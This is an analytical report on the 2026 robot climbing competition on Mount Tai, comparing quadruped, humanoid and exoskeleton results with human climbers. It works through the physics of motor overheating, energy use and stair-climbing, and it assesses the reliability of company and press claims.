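Cyvet was the smallest four-legged robot at the event. It weighs 15 kg, while its maker, UNIUBI, put its larger rivals at 40 to 65 kg, according to Beijing News (新京报), *最小参赛机器人征战泰山！宇泛“灵猫”自主竞速排位赛第一* (2026). UNIUBI began in face recognition and took eight months to bring Cyvet from first drawings to mass production. The company says Cyvet can carry 20 kg and has a battery life of 5.5 hours, according to 凤凰网科技, *宇泛四足机器人“灵猫”亮相WRC2026* (2026).

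Cyvet climbed without remote control, a preset path or a battery change, according to 钛媒体's *宇泛“灵猫”完成3.9公里山地全自主通行*. But its developers knew the route well, having spent two weeks at the mountain adapting the software to slippery steps and to visitors crossing in front of the robot.

A company's test time is hard to compare with a race time, mainly because the company can choose its best run. UNIUBI's 35:47 was the best time of the test phase, and the company did not say how many attempts it made. If a robot's times vary with a standard deviation of three minutes, the fastest of ten runs would be, on average, about four and a half minutes faster than a typical one. A robot that usually takes a little over 40 minutes could then produce a 35:47.

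In a race, the robot also has to perform at a fixed time, whatever the weather and with other robots on the path, while referees time it and add penalties. In a test, the company can wait for a dry day and an empty path, and it decides what counts as a valid run.

Cyvet's own results are a good reason for caution. Beijing News reports that it competed in both the speed and load-carrying events, but it did not finish in the top two in the speed race. It would have won easily if it had repeated its test time without a penalty, and the scoring favoured autonomous robots. The reports based on the company's information give its test time but not its race time.

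Beijing News also reports that Cyvet came first in qualifying for "autonomous" speed, but 快科技 gives first place to GENISOM's robot. Both reports can be right if the organisers ranked autonomous robots separately or if the rankings come from different days. The 35:47 time cannot have counted in a ranking that another robot won in an hour, because it is faster.

### Compared with people

The robots were faster than some people but not others. The table lists the published times in order, with the rate of ascent for each, assuming a climb of 600 m.

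| Climber | Time | Ascent per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers in general | 2–3 hours | 200–300 m | CCTV News, July launch notice |
| Ordinary walkers | 1.5–2 hours | 300–400 m | Zhang; 快科技 |
| GENISOM AI's robot dog, qualifying | about 1 hour | about 600 m | 快科技 |
| Keen hill-walker | nearly 1 hour | just over 600 m | CCTV News, November preview |
| Lingyi's A2, official time | 43:41 | about 820 m | Zhang |
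| Professional climbing companions | 40–45 minutes | 800–900 m | Beijing News |
| Lingyi's A2, without penalty | 41:41 | about 860 m | 杨 |
| UNIUBI AI's Cyvet, best test | 35:47 | about 1,000 m | Zhang |

International coverage mostly used the slower human figures. *Robots race up China's sacred Mount Tai carrying eggs and watermelons* (2026), for instance, compares the winning time with CCTV's estimate that most tourists need at least two hours. The winner was much faster, but tourists aren't racing, and they stop to rest and look at the temples.

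Climbing companions are a better comparison. Visitors pay them to come along on the climb, so they know the steps well and are very fit. Both of the A2's times fall within their range of 40 to 45 minutes. The range appears in an article based on information from UNIUBI, which had an interest in a figure that its own robot could beat, so it may overstate how long companions take.

The race reports do not include a competitive runner's time for this section, but one can be estimated from "vertical kilometre" races, in which the best mountain runners climb 1,000 m in less than 29 minutes, or more than 2,000 m an hour. Those courses are much steeper than Mount Tai's, so runners gain height faster on them. Even at half that rate, a runner would reach Zhongtianmen in under 36 minutes. That is an average of about 6.5 km/h, which seems well within the reach of a trained mountain runner on a 15% gradient,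 even with uneven steps.

Li Jinxiang, a marketing manager at GENISOM, told Xinhua that robots were now unquestionably faster than people in pure climbing speed, though they still needed technicians to follow them. The winning time supports his claim about speed for tourists and most hikers, but the companions were about as fast as the A2, and a good mountain runner would very probably have beaten every robot in the race.

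## The humanoid race

The Zhishen Lingyue team won the humanoid speed race, covering the 1.6 km from Hongmen to Doumu Palace in 27 minutes 26 seconds. Its robot was a Yinyi NE01 from GENISOM AI, whose robot dog had come first in four-legged qualifying. The E1 from Yobotics came second in 36 minutes 18 seconds, according to Zhang. It is unknown who came third, or how many humanoids started and finished.

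The robots set off one at a time, a little over a minute apart, according to 界面新闻's *宇树机器人因过热退出登泰山大赛 被担架抬下山* (2026), so the first to finish was not necessarily the fastest. The NE01 was the fastest, and it also crossed the line first, at 11:24, according to a caption in Phoenix's photo report.

It is also unclear what the official time includes. 央视新闻's *3100级台阶极限竞速 五大“门派”机器人登泰山有多硬核* (2026) describes a weighting for autonomy in the four-legged speed race but none for humanoids, so the 27:26 may be plain elapsed time, with or without penalties. Xinhua reported that many humanoids still needed a person to control them, and the time does not show how much of the route the NE01 found by itself.

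### Comparing the humanoids with the robot dogs

The humanoid winner finished in 27:26, compared with 43:41 for Lingyi's robot dog, but on an easier course. The humanoid course was about two-fifths as long as the dog's and had a fifth of the steps, all of them on the gentlest part of the path.

Zhang describes the 3.9 km course and gives the E1's time without saying that humanoids ran a shorter one, so a reader could conclude that even the second-placed humanoid had beaten the best robot dog by seven minutes. AFP did mention a "shorter race course", and 东木褚 warned on Huxiu that comparing the two winning times without giving the routes creates a false ranking.

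The average rates are a better guide. The last column shows the number of stone steps climbed, not the robot's strides.

| Robot | Stretch | Length | Steps | Time | Speed | Steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NE01 | Hongmen to Doumu Palace | 1.6 km | over 600 | 27:26 | 3.5 km/h | 0.4 |
| E1 | Hongmen to Doumu Palace | 1.6 km | over 600 | 36:18 | 2.6 km/h | 0.3 |
| NE01 | Doumu Palace to Hutian Pavilion | about 1.7 km | about 1,500 | 55:34 | 1.8 km/h | 0.4 |
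| Lingyi's A2 (robot dog) | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen | 3.9 km | over 3,100 | 43:41 | 5.4 km/h | 1.2 |

The NE01's 3.5 km/h is a slow walk for a person. Its second stretch gives the fairest comparison with the robot dog because it has about 880 steps per kilometre, close to the 800 or so on the dog's whole course. The humanoids' official course has fewer than 400. On that second stretch, the best humanoid moved at about a third of the best robot dog's speed.

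### The optional climb to Hutian Pavilion

The Zhishen Lingyue team chose to continue to Hutian Pavilion and won the 勇闯巅峰奖 (roughly, the "Brave the Peak" prize) for it, with a time of 55 minutes 34 seconds.

The robot took 55:34 to get from Doumu Palace to Hutian Pavilion, according to 东木褚. Xinhua's race-day report links that time to the optional stretch but does not specify where timing began.

The robot's speeds support this reading. If 55:34 was the time for the upper stretch alone, the robot slowed by almost half where the path got steeper, as one would expect. If 55:34 were the total from Hongmen, the robot would have spent only 28 minutes 8 seconds on the upper stretch, averaging 3.6 km/h. It is very hard to believe that it went slightly faster there than on the gentle part below while climbing more than twice as many steps.

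The two times add up to exactly 1 hour 23 minutes for 3.3 km and about 2,100 steps, excluding any stop at Doumu Palace. The organisers shortened the official course, but on the day the NE01 covered all of the ground in the September plan. At least one humanoid could therefore have finished the original course, though nobody has published how often people helped it or changed its battery on the way.

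The number of other teams that tried the optional stretch is unknown. Xinhua and 东木褚 give a time only for the winner. If no other robot reached Hutian Pavilion, the NE01 won the prize just for getting there, with no other time to beat.

Xing Li, an algorithm engineer at GENISOM, told Xinhua that the many differently shaped steps severely tested a humanoid's balance. He said the company had learned from the race what to improve in climbing and carrying loads, and what to adjust for mass production.

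### Falls and broken parts

Several humanoids lost their balance, and some fell shortly after setting off, according to Xinhua's *On Mount Tai, a tough test for China's robots*. An AFP report carried by CBS News described two other accidents from CCTV footage. A humanoid wearing a bandana collapsed on the cobbles, and engineers rushed in to repair it. A second robot fell down some steps and ended up next to a bin. AFP did not name the teams or say whether either robot continued.

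Nobody has published a cause for any of these falls. Humanoids fall more often than robot dogs because they are taller and stand on a smaller area, which leaves less room for error, but this doesn't explain any particular fall. A missed step, a slipping foot, a broken part and an operator's mistake can all look the same on video.

One mechanical failure has a clearer cause. Zhang Guoteng, the Shandong University professor, said that screws in one humanoid's foot broke during continuous walking, 东木褚 reports. Each stride loads and unloads the foot, so small parts go through thousands of cycles on a climb like this. Before the race, GENISOM's team also repeatedly broke what 东木褚 calls the "foot chain" (脚链), probably a linkage at the ankle. The team evidently found a repair or a gait that lasted for 2,100 steps.

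Some robots finished unsteadily. According to Phoenix's report on the withdrawal, Jimu News reporters saw the first finisher sway and stagger on the last flight of steps, at times going "one step up, three steps back". Jimu did not name the robot. If the reporters meant the first humanoid, it was the winner, the NE01, which came close to failing near the finish.

In Science and Technology Daily's *机器人登泰山“中暑”暴露哪些短板* (2026), Zhang Weimin, a robotics professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who also chairs a robotics company, said the robots staggered because they were not yet good enough at coordinating ground sensing, foothold planning, contact force control and whole-body balance. This is a reasonable explanation of why robots stagger in general, but it is not based on an examination of the machines that fell.

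### The robot on the stretcher

In the most widely shared failure, a humanoid overheated and left the course on a stretcher. The story came from Jimu News, a large outlet based in Hubei province, whose reporters were on the mountain and spoke to the robot's operator. Jiemian News and Phoenix repeated it within hours and credited Jimu. Many headlines then called the machine "Unitree's robot", and the story became one of the top searches on the social network Weibo.

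The robot was a Unitree G1, but it was the Yongda Zhicheng team's robot and Unitree had not entered it. The team had adapted the G1's development version, which is meant for buyers who want to write their own software. The operator said it was the same model that had performed at the Spring Festival Gala, CCTV's New Year television show. According to Jimu, heat caused a problem partway through the race, and the operator withdrew the robot for safety. Staff then carried it down on a stretcher.

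Phoenix's photo report, by journalists from the Shandong outlet Dazhong News, also has a picture of staff moving a robot on a stretcher. The caption does not identify the robot, and porters also carried down robots that had stopped at Doumu Palace as planned, so the picture is weaker support for Jimu's story than it seems.

Some later accounts made the climb sound longer than it was. InternetUA's *Випробування для техніки. Робот Unitree G1 перегрівся під час сходження на гору* (2026), for instance, says the G1 had to climb 3.9 km and more than 3,100 steps. The humanoid race was 1.6 km long and the G1 did not finish it, so it overheated on the easiest part of the mountain, probably well within the two hours of battery life that Unitree advertises.

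It is unknown which part overheated. An anonymous expert at a government research institute told Science and Technology Daily that such a robot overheats because it produces heat faster than it can get rid of it, not because of warm weather. On stairs, the hip, knee and ankle motors must produce large forces for a long time while turning slowly.

The physics of an electric motor shows why this is a problem. Most of the heat at low speed comes from current in the windings, and the current is proportional to the torque:

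heat per second = R × (τ ÷ k)²

Here R is the electrical resistance of the windings, τ is the torque and k is the torque the motor produces per ampere. Heat rises with the square of the torque, so a climb that needs 1.5 times the torque produces 2.25 times the heat. A motor also heats up when it holds a bent knee still, although it does no mechanical work.

A motor's temperature also depends on how long it has been working. Under a steady load, it warms quickly at first, then more slowly until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Suppose a motor reaches 63% of its total temperature rise in 15 minutes. It would reach 23% during a four-minute dance and 86% during a half-hour climb. A robot can therefore perform hard movements on a stage without trouble and still overheat on a long staircase.

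The G1 cools some of its parts with moving air. Larger motors and better cooling would help, but they would add weight for the legs to lift. The expert described this as a trade-off between agility and endurance.

Unitree offered a different explanation, suggesting that the team might have entered the development version without tuning it properly, according to InternetUA, which drew on the technology site Interesting Engineering. This is plausible, since a poor gait can make the motors work harder than necessary, and both explanations could be true. But Unitree had an obvious interest in blaming the preparation rather than the robot, and it did not say which component had overheated.

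### The E1 and the climb of June 2025

The E1 that came second is 1.38 m tall and weighs 39 kg, according to Global Times. Its maker, Yobotics, is based in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, and gave the robot a local name, Xingzhe Taishan ("Walker Taishan").

On 18 June 2025, a robot of that name became the first humanoid to climb Mount Tai, according to China Daily's *Jinan-made robot wins 100m at World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025). Global Times calls it the first robot in the industry to attempt the climb. China Daily's narrower claim is easier to believe, because robot dogs have been hauling supplies and rubbish on Mount Tai in recent years.

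China Daily covers the climb in one sentence. It gives no starting point, finish or duration, and does not say whether people steered the robot, held it on a rope or changed its batteries. "Climbed Mount Tai" could mean that the robot reached the summit, reached Zhongtianmen or climbed a shorter section.

Based on its race result, the E1 would need about 2 hours 15 minutes to reach Zhongtianmen without stops, if it slowed down on the steeper ground by the same proportion as the NE01 did. The summit is almost 700 m higher, so the whole climb would take nearly five hours at the same average rate of ascent. A robot of this size would almost certainly need fresh batteries on the way, and people to change them. The 2025 robot may well have been slower, as Yobotics had another 16 months to improve it before the race.

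China Daily also reported that the robot could climb steps up to 25 cm high, run steadily at 7.2 km/h and reach a top speed of 4 m/s. It won a 100-metre exhibition race at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025. Most of Mount Tai's steps are no higher than 25 cm, but some may be too narrow for the robot's foot.

On the mountain, the E1 averaged 0.73 m/s, less than a fifth of that top speed. Despite a home advantage and a robot with earlier experience of Mount Tai, Yobotics finished almost nine minutes behind GENISOM on the 1.6 km course.

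## The load-carrying race

In the load-carrying race, four-legged robots carried goods from the square at Hongmen up to Hutian Pavilion, a climb of 3.3 km and about 2,100 steps. The event imitated the work of Mount Tai's porters. A robot from Lingsi, a company in the southern province of Guangdong, won in 1 hour 51 minutes 29 seconds, according to Xinhua.

That is an average of 1.8 km/h, or about one stone step every three seconds. The winner of the speed race, which carried no cargo, averaged 5.4 km/h on a longer and steeper course. Even the best humanoid, GENISOM's NE01, covered the same 3.3 km faster, in 1 hour 23 minutes plus any stop at Doumu Palace. The weight of the cargo is probably only part of the reason, because the robots carrying loads also had to stop on the way for loading and unloading.

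### The medallists

Lingsi (灵锶智能) is from Zhongshan and raced as the Lingshi team (灵狮队). Both names are transliterations because the race reports don't give official English ones. It won with a D50, a model with ordinary feet. *3100多级台阶硬核闯关！中山产机器人泰山登顶夺一金二铜* (2026), from the local news site 中山网, credits the win to fully autonomous navigation, a combination of several sensors and the company's own motion-control software. The article's photographs come from the company, and these claims probably do too. The article also reports that the D50 came third in the speed race.

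A Unitree B2 came second in the load-carrying race. Lingsi's D50WS, which has wheels on its legs, came third, so the rules allowed wheeled legs. The D50WS finished behind Lingsi's footed model, but each ran only once, so the result is weak evidence about whether wheels help on this course.

It is less clear whose robot the B2 was. 杨 credits it to Shanghai Gaoyi Technology, which also came second in the speed race. But Chen Xiyun, who led the team from Unitree's subsidiary Lingyi, told CCTV, according to 华龙网, that "we" had four robot dogs in the competition, and that they took first and second in the speed race and second with cargo. Both accounts can be right if Gaoyi was running robots on Unitree's behalf. In that case, one manufacturer was behind the A2's first and second places in the speed race, rather than two independent teams.

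### What the robots carried

Reports of how much the robots carried differ by a factor of five. Jimu News reporters watched teams load their robots and saw several set off with two watermelons and two trays of eggs. At 5 kg per melon and 1.5 kg per tray, enough for about 30 small eggs, that load would weigh 13 kg.

杨 gives a much heavier load for the B2, 66 kg of cargo, or 74 kg including the frame that held it. Chen's description of his team's cargo fits this heavier load. He listed four cases of mineral water, four cases of instant noodles and four thermos flasks. If each case of water held 24 half-litre bottles, the water alone would weigh 48 kg.

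CCTV News (央视新闻) summarised the rule as requiring each robot to carry its own weight in goods, including fragile ones. The B2 weighs about 60 kg, so a 66 kg load roughly matches the rule. A 13 kg load would be too light for most of the robots, since UNIUBI said the larger robot dogs weighed 40 to 65 kg.

The most likely explanation is that the cargo changed along the way. 杨 gives the 66 kg only for the stretch from Wanxian Tower to Doumu Palace, which is less than half of the course. The robots that Jimu's reporters saw may have started with the melons and eggs and taken on heavier goods later. Alternatively, the organisers may have applied the weight rule loosely, or the 13 kg may have been only the fragile part of a larger load. The weight of the winning D50's load is unknown.

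A rule based on body weight favours small robots, because doubling every dimension of a robot makes it about eight times heavier but its legs only about four times stronger. UNIUBI's 15 kg Cyvet, which also entered this race, is rated to carry 20 kg, more than its own weight. It would still have delivered less than a quarter of the B2's cargo, and a shop on the mountain needs the same weight of goods whatever the size of the robot carrying them.

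The shape of the cargo also caused trouble. Chen said that stacking the flasks on top would raise the centre of gravity so far that the load could pull the robot over. His team had a frame and cloth pouches made for the race, and hung the flasks at the sides. If the four flasks weigh 10 kg and the pouches hold them 60 cm lower, the centre of mass of a robot and load weighing 134 kg together drops by about 4.5 cm. The team also changed the software so that the robot walked in a lower crouch.

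Zhou Tong of Yobotics told Xinhua that a robot also has to allow for shifting cargo at every step of the climb.

### Task points and scoring

The September plan included five task points along the course, and CCTV's race-day summary mentions several points where teams had to load and unload goods. The points' final number and positions are not public. If Yang's figures refer to the distance between two of them, one was at Wanxian Tower and the other at Doumu Palace.

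A robot dog without an arm cannot pick up a crate, so people almost certainly did the lifting. Jimu's reporters saw the teams lift the crates themselves at the start. If the clock kept running at the task points, the winning time includes an unknown amount of human work, and the robot climbed faster than 1.8 km/h.

Robots lost points for damaged goods, according to CCTV and Xinhua's English-language report. Neither gives the penalty for a broken egg or a cracked melon, or explains how the organisers combined points with time. Xinhua gives the winner's result only as a time. The judges may have converted damage into extra minutes, or they may have ranked the robots by points, with the press reporting the time because it was easier to understand.

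Nobody has published how many eggs survived, although the eggs were the main test of how smoothly the robots walked. A robot can climb quickly by letting its feet strike the stone hard, and its finishing time would not show this. Li Jinxiang, GENISOM's marketing manager, said his company had to think about how to carry the eggs steadily and keep breakages low, but he did not report the outcome.

### Why the first robot to finish did not win

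Li told Xinhua that GENISOM's robot dog started second, overtook the robot that had started first and was the first to cross the line at Hutian Pavilion. It did not win, and the B2 and the D50WS took second and third place.

The staggered start may explain this, though Xinhua does not say so. According to its English-language report, robots carrying cargo left at two-minute intervals, so the tenth robot would have started 16 minutes after the second. If GENISOM's robot started second and the tenth robot finished 10 minutes behind it, the tenth robot climbed 6 minutes faster.

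Only one robot started before GENISOM's, so at least two of the three medallists started after it and could have been faster without overtaking it. GENISOM's robot started after the first robot and finished before it, so GENISOM's must have had the shorter elapsed time. If the first robot to start was the D50, elapsed time cannot explain the result, and the scoring must have decided it.

GENISOM's robot may have broken more eggs or lost time to penalties, such as those for getting help from its team. 东木褚 describes such penalties and a weighting for autonomy in the speed race, but it is unclear whether either applied to the load-carrying race.

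The robot also had to restart twice because its motors overheated. Li considered finishing a victory in itself and said data from such extreme conditions would be valuable for development.

### Why cargo overheats a motor

The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, as the overheated G1 in the humanoid race illustrated. An extra 20% of torque needs 20% more current and produces 44% more heat (1.2² = 1.44).

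The torque that a robot needs to hold itself up is roughly proportional to the weight on its legs. This gives a rough idea of what the different loads do to the motors:

| Robot | Cargo | Total weight compared with empty robot | Heat from holding up the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg (example) | 13 kg | 1.26 times | 1.6 times |
| 50 kg (example) | 50 kg, its own weight | 2 times | 4 times |
| Unitree B2, about 60 kg | 74 kg with frame | 2.2 times | 5 times |

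These figures leave out the torque for swinging the legs forward, which hardly depends on the cargo, so the total heat rises somewhat less.

Climbing more slowly reduces the force of each push and landing, but the legs still have to hold up the load, and for longer. The motor also becomes less efficient as it warms. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.39% per °C, so windings that are 60°C hotter produce about 23% more heat from the same current.

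A low crouch, like the one Chen's team used for balance, makes the problem worse. The torque at a knee depends on how far the knee sticks out from the line between hip and foot. In a simple leg with two equal halves, bending the thigh from 30° to 45° away from vertical increases the knee torque by 41% and doubles the heat. If each half is 35 cm long, this lowers the body by about 11 cm. Teams therefore have to trade a lower risk of tipping over against a higher risk of overheating.

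Motor electronics usually cut the current at a set temperature, before the heat damages the insulation or weakens the magnets. This probably explains why GENISOM's robot had to restart. A robot that stands still under its load keeps heating its motors, so to cool them it has to lie down or hand over the cargo. If a resting motor loses 63% of its extra temperature in 15 minutes, it loses half in about 10 minutes. Two stops of that length would take up nearly a fifth of the winner's time, though the length of GENISOM's stops is unknown.

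### The energy needed for the climb

The least energy that can lift a robot and its cargo up the mountain is

E = m × g × h

where m is the total mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and h is the height gained. Li Feng, a deputy director of the Mount Tai scenic area, told Xinhua that a 2.6 km section of the route rises about 400 m. That is the length the September plan gave for the way from Wanxian Tower to Hutian Pavilion. The race started a little lower, so 400 m slightly understates its ascent.

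Lifting a 50 kg robot and 13 kg of cargo 400 metres takes 63 × 9.8 × 400 ≈ 247,000 joules, or 69 watt-hours. The melons and eggs account for 14 of those watt-hours, about as much as a phone battery holds. Over the winner's time, the total averages 37 watts.

A real robot uses far more. If it draws an average of 400 watts, a plausible figure for a robot of this size, it uses about 740 watt-hours in 1 hour 51 minutes, nearly 11 times the minimum. Much of the extra energy becomes heat in the motors as they hold up the load. The robot also uses energy to swing each leg forward and stop it, and loses some in the gears and whenever a foot hits the stone. A computer and sensors drawing 60 watts would use 111 watt-hours, more than the minimum needed for the climb.

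The teams had trouble predicting how much energy the climb would take. 东木褚 lists higher battery use than expected among the faults at the event, along with broken foot parts. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a battery pack would need to weigh about 3.7 kg to supply 740 watt-hours for the climb, with nothing left for the way down. Any spare battery the robot carries reduces the cargo it can carry.

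### Porters and working robots

Robots already do some of this work on Mount Tai. Wang Yunpeng, a deputy supervisor at the mountain's property-management company, told Xinhua that robots had moved from trials to regular use in recent years and had taken over part of the repetitive, strenuous work of bringing up supplies and clearing rubbish. Xinhua's English-language report adds that these are robot dogs and that the terrain remains difficult for them.

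Neither report gives the robots' models, number, loads or costs, or how many people accompany them. "Part of the work" could mean a few robots on one easy stretch or a daily service along the whole path. Wang's company is responsible for work on the mountain, so his account is good evidence that the robots are in use, but it does not show that they are cheaper or more reliable than porters.

The race reports also leave out what porters carry and earn, so a direct comparison is impossible. If a robot costs 400,000 yuan and works 300 days a year for three years, its purchase price comes to 444 yuan a day. With two trips a day carrying 66 kg each, that is 3.4 yuan per kilogram delivered, before repairs and electricity. Paying an operator 300 yuan a day to walk with it raises the cost to 5.6 yuan per kilogram. Any saving over porters therefore depends heavily on whether the robot can work without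 a person beside it.

The race was also easier than the porters' job in two ways. First, the robots only had to go up. A working robot also has to come down, often carrying rubbish, and tests by Zhu and colleagues suggested that descending can be harder than climbing. Second, the course ended at Hutian Pavilion, 1,000 steps below Zhongtianmen. Vehicles can reach Zhongtianmen by road, so carriers are most needed above it, on the long stairway towards the summit.

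## The exoskeleton event and the all-terrain challenge

In the exoskeleton event, people wearing powered frames climbed the full 3.9 km from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen to test how much the devices reduced the effort. Nobody appears to have published the results, the number of entrants or how the judges measured effort. On the afternoon of the race, 快科技 wrote that the results would follow, but that evening Xinhua named winners only for the other three official events. Two days later 人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, did the same in *第1回世界ロボット泰山登山大会が開催 ロボットが5カテゴリーで対決* (2026). A picture in Phoenix's photo report shows some wearers reaching the finish at Zhongtianmen.

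The missing measure matters because a finishing time mostly reflects the wearer's fitness. A fair test would have each person climb twice at the same pace, once with the exoskeleton and once without, while a mask measured their oxygen use. The device has to be removed for the comparison climb, not just switched off, because the wearer would still be carrying its weight. Heart rate is easier to record on a mountain, but heat and excitement also raise it.

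If the city counted the exoskeleton teams in its overall finishing rate of 86.5%, the rate for the robots alone was probably lower, because a person can walk to the finish even if the exoskeleton breaks down.

### How a hip exoskeleton works

A hip exoskeleton has a belt around the waist, a motor beside each hip and a cuff around each thigh. When the wearer steps up, the motor pushes the thigh backwards relative to the body, which helps straighten the hip. It then helps lift that leg towards the next step.

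MileBot, a company in Anhui province, makes a walking aid that weighs 1.8 kg, or about 2 kg with its battery. Its regional manager, Dai Hui, told Xinhua's English-language service that the device recognises different ways of walking, including the shorter steps of some older people, and adjusts its help to match. Xinhua does not say whether MileBot entered the race.

To help at the right moment, the software has to know how far through the stride each leg is. MileBot has not published its method, but a common one treats the thigh as a pendulum that swings back and forth once per stride:

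φ = atan2(−θ̇/ω, θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the angle of the thigh, θ₀ is the middle of its range, θ̇ is how fast the angle is changing, and ω is the stride rate in radians per second. The function atan2 turns its two inputs into an angle φ, called the phase, which is 0° when the thigh is at its highest and 180° when it is furthest back.

Suppose someone climbs the 3,100 steps in an hour. Each leg then completes a stride, which covers two stone steps, in about 2.3 seconds. If the thigh swings between 10° and 60° and is now at 35°, moving back at 68° per second, the phase is 90°. The wearer is halfway through pushing up, so the motor should push hardest. A simple rule that does this is

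τ = −τmax × sin φ

where τmax is the motor's greatest torque and a negative value pushes the thigh backwards.

The phase describes the present stride, and the device has to predict the next one from the wearer's recent movements. According to 人民網日本語版, exoskeletons use their sensors to detect whether the wearer is walking, climbing stairs or standing still. A sudden stop halfway up a flight of stairs is probably hardest to handle, because the earlier rhythm suggests another push. China Daily (2026) reports that a different exoskeleton can recognise a movement and match the wearer's gait within 30 milliseconds, little more than 1% of the stride time in this example.

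A late push is less useful, and a very late one makes the climb harder. With the rule above, the energy that the motor adds per leg and stride is

W = π × A × τmax × cos δ

where A is half the thigh's range of movement in radians and δ is the delay, expressed as an angle. For a range of 50° and a torque of 15 newton-metres, a perfectly timed motor adds about 21 joules. If the push comes a quarter of a stride late, the gain is zero, and beyond that the motor works against the wearer.

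MileBot's device can also add resistance on purpose. Dai said this setting makes walking on level ground feel more like going uphill and is intended for physical training. The device can also help only one leg, which Dai said could improve the gait of people partly paralysed on one side by a stroke. In the formula, this means a separate τmax for each leg. The company began with medical devices, and several hospitals have used its exoskeletons for rehabilitation, but Xinhua gives no measurements of how well any of these settings work.

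### Does it save 30 to 50% of the effort?

The exoskeletons that tourists can rent on Mount Tai come from another company, Kenqing Technology of Shenzhen. China Daily's *Exoskeletons take visitors to top of Taishan Mountain* (2025) puts their assistance at 30 to 50%. *登泰山不费腿，新款AI助力机器人10月投放* (葛, 2026) reports that Wang Houzhe, a senior manager at the tourism group that developed them with Kenqing, gave the same range for a newer model. Neither report explains what the percentage refers to, who took part in any test or what the exoskeletons were compared with.

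A rough calculation suggests that it is not a share of the work of climbing. Sixth Tone's *In China, Tourists Can Take a Hike* gives a maximum torque of 15 newton-metres for a Kenqing device, also weighing 1.8 kg, on trial at a canyon in Hubei. At a cuff 30 cm below the hip, that torque produces a push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

Lifting a 70 kg person up a 19 cm step takes about 130 joules. The exoskeleton supplies 21 joules to each leg per stride, and each stride covers two stone steps, so it provides 21 joules of help per step. Lifting the device and its battery, which together weigh about 2 kg, takes nearly 4 joules. The net gain is about 17 joules, or 13% of the work without a device. Even a motor that pushed at full torque the whole time would raise this only to about 17%.

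The claim makes more sense as a share of hip torque. If a wearer's hip needs 30 to 50 newton-metres on a stair, which is plausible for an adult, 15 newton-metres is 30 to 50% of that. But the knee also does much of the lifting on stairs, and a device that ends at the thigh does not drive the knee.

Mechanical work is also an imperfect guide to how much energy the wearer saves, because wearers may tense their muscles against the device or change how they walk. Laboratory trials of portable hip exoskeletons have generally found that people use roughly 5 to 20% less energy walking with the device than without it. Mount Tai's uneven steps are harder to predict than a treadmill, so the saving there could well be at the lower end.

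### Renting a pair of legs

Visitors to Mount Tai were already paying to use exoskeletons before the race. A trial of ten devices began on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Chinese New Year, at 60 to 80 yuan per use. More than 200 people tried them in a week, half of them elderly, according to Jiang's CNN report, *Robotic exoskeletons help Chinese tourists climb the country’s most punishing mountain*. That is about three users per device per day. The full climb takes around six hours, so most users probably wore the device for only part of it.

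Wang planned to have 200 devices on sale by March and to raise production to 3,000 by June, according to China Daily's *Robots help climbers conquer Taishan* (2025). By December 2025 there were 500 on the mountain, and 葛 gives the same number in September 2026. The rental fleet seems to have stopped growing, but this does not prove that the plan failed, because it may have included devices for sale elsewhere.

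The price helps explain the operator's interest. Wang estimated that a device costs under 10,000 yuan. At 70 yuan per use, it would pay for itself after about 143 rentals, or seven weeks if rented as often as in the trial, not counting wages, batteries and repairs. Recent reports do not give the current rental price.

Users mostly liked the devices. A 68-year-old visitor told Xinhua that it felt as if someone were pulling him uphill. The most detailed criticism comes from a 29-year-old content creator, using the name Jacky, who wore one for half an hour. He told Jiang that it made climbing easier, but that he felt like a "puppet" while wearing it and clumsy and tired after taking it off. Putting it on and taking it off required help. It also got in the way when he tied his shoelaces or used the toilet, and squatting all the way down could break the straps.

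Jacky also wanted a longer battery life. Wang told Chinese media that two batteries lasted about five hours, an hour less than the usual climb to the summit. The operator at the canyon in Hubei estimated three to five hours. Once the battery is empty, the wearer carries 2 kg of extra weight, so the tourism group planned places to change batteries along the path.

It also announced a new model, Daidong (岱动), for October 2026. Wang said it would weigh less than 2 kg, fold into a backpack and use a camera to recognise steps, steep slopes and gravel. A camera could help predict the next stride because it can show the end of a flight of steps before the wearer reaches it. 葛 learned of the model on a press trip in September, and it is unclear whether Daidong reached the mountain in time for the race.

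China Daily credits the exoskeletons with a significant increase in visitors, including a 28% rise in elderly tourists by October 2025. This is hard to believe, because if all 500 devices were used once a day for a week, they would serve 3,500 people, while more than 400,000 visited the mountain during the 2025 Spring Festival holiday alone. Publicity about the devices may have attracted people who never wore one, but the article contains no evidence for that.

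Other tourist sites also rent out exoskeletons. Qiyun Mountain in Anhui had more than 20 during the National Day holiday in October 2026, according to Xinhua, which said they push on the way up and cushion the legs on the way down. Leg muscles act as brakes on a descent, and they do this badly when tired. The organisers of the race did not publish their measurements, which could not have shown whether exoskeletons help on the way down because the race went only uphill.

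### Wheels, tracks and balls

The all-terrain challenge was the display event, open to wheeled, tracked, spherical and mixed designs, according to CCTV News (央视新闻). At least one tracked robot took part, since Xinhua published a photograph of it on the course. No list of entrants, times or ranking appears to be public, and as a display event, the challenge may not have had a winner. It is also unknown whether any of the machines tried the 2,800 steps in the September plan.

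Stairs are a hard test for a wheel. When a wheel meets a step, it has to pivot over the edge. The horizontal push at the axle that starts this is

F = W × √(2rh − h²) ÷ (r − h)

where W is the weight on the wheel, r is its radius and h is the height of the step. For a wheel with a radius of 20 cm, this gives:

| Step height | Push needed |
|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.9 times the weight on the wheel |
| 10 cm | 1.7 times |
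| 15 cm | 3.9 times |
| 19 cm | 20 times |

As the step approaches the height of the axle, the push acts almost straight into the stone and has little leverage to lift the wheel. At 20 cm the formula divides by zero, and no horizontal push can lift the wheel.

A motor in the wheel helps because the tyre can then grip the edge and pull itself up. Without a push from the other wheels, the friction coefficient it needs is the same ratio as in the table. Rubber on dry stone might reach 0.8, enough for this wheel to climb a step of about 4 cm, and the limit is lower on wet stone. A robot with four driven wheels can climb a higher step because the rear wheels press the front ones against it. Robots with wheels on their legs, like Lingsi's D50WS in the load-carrying race, can instead lift the wheel onto the step.

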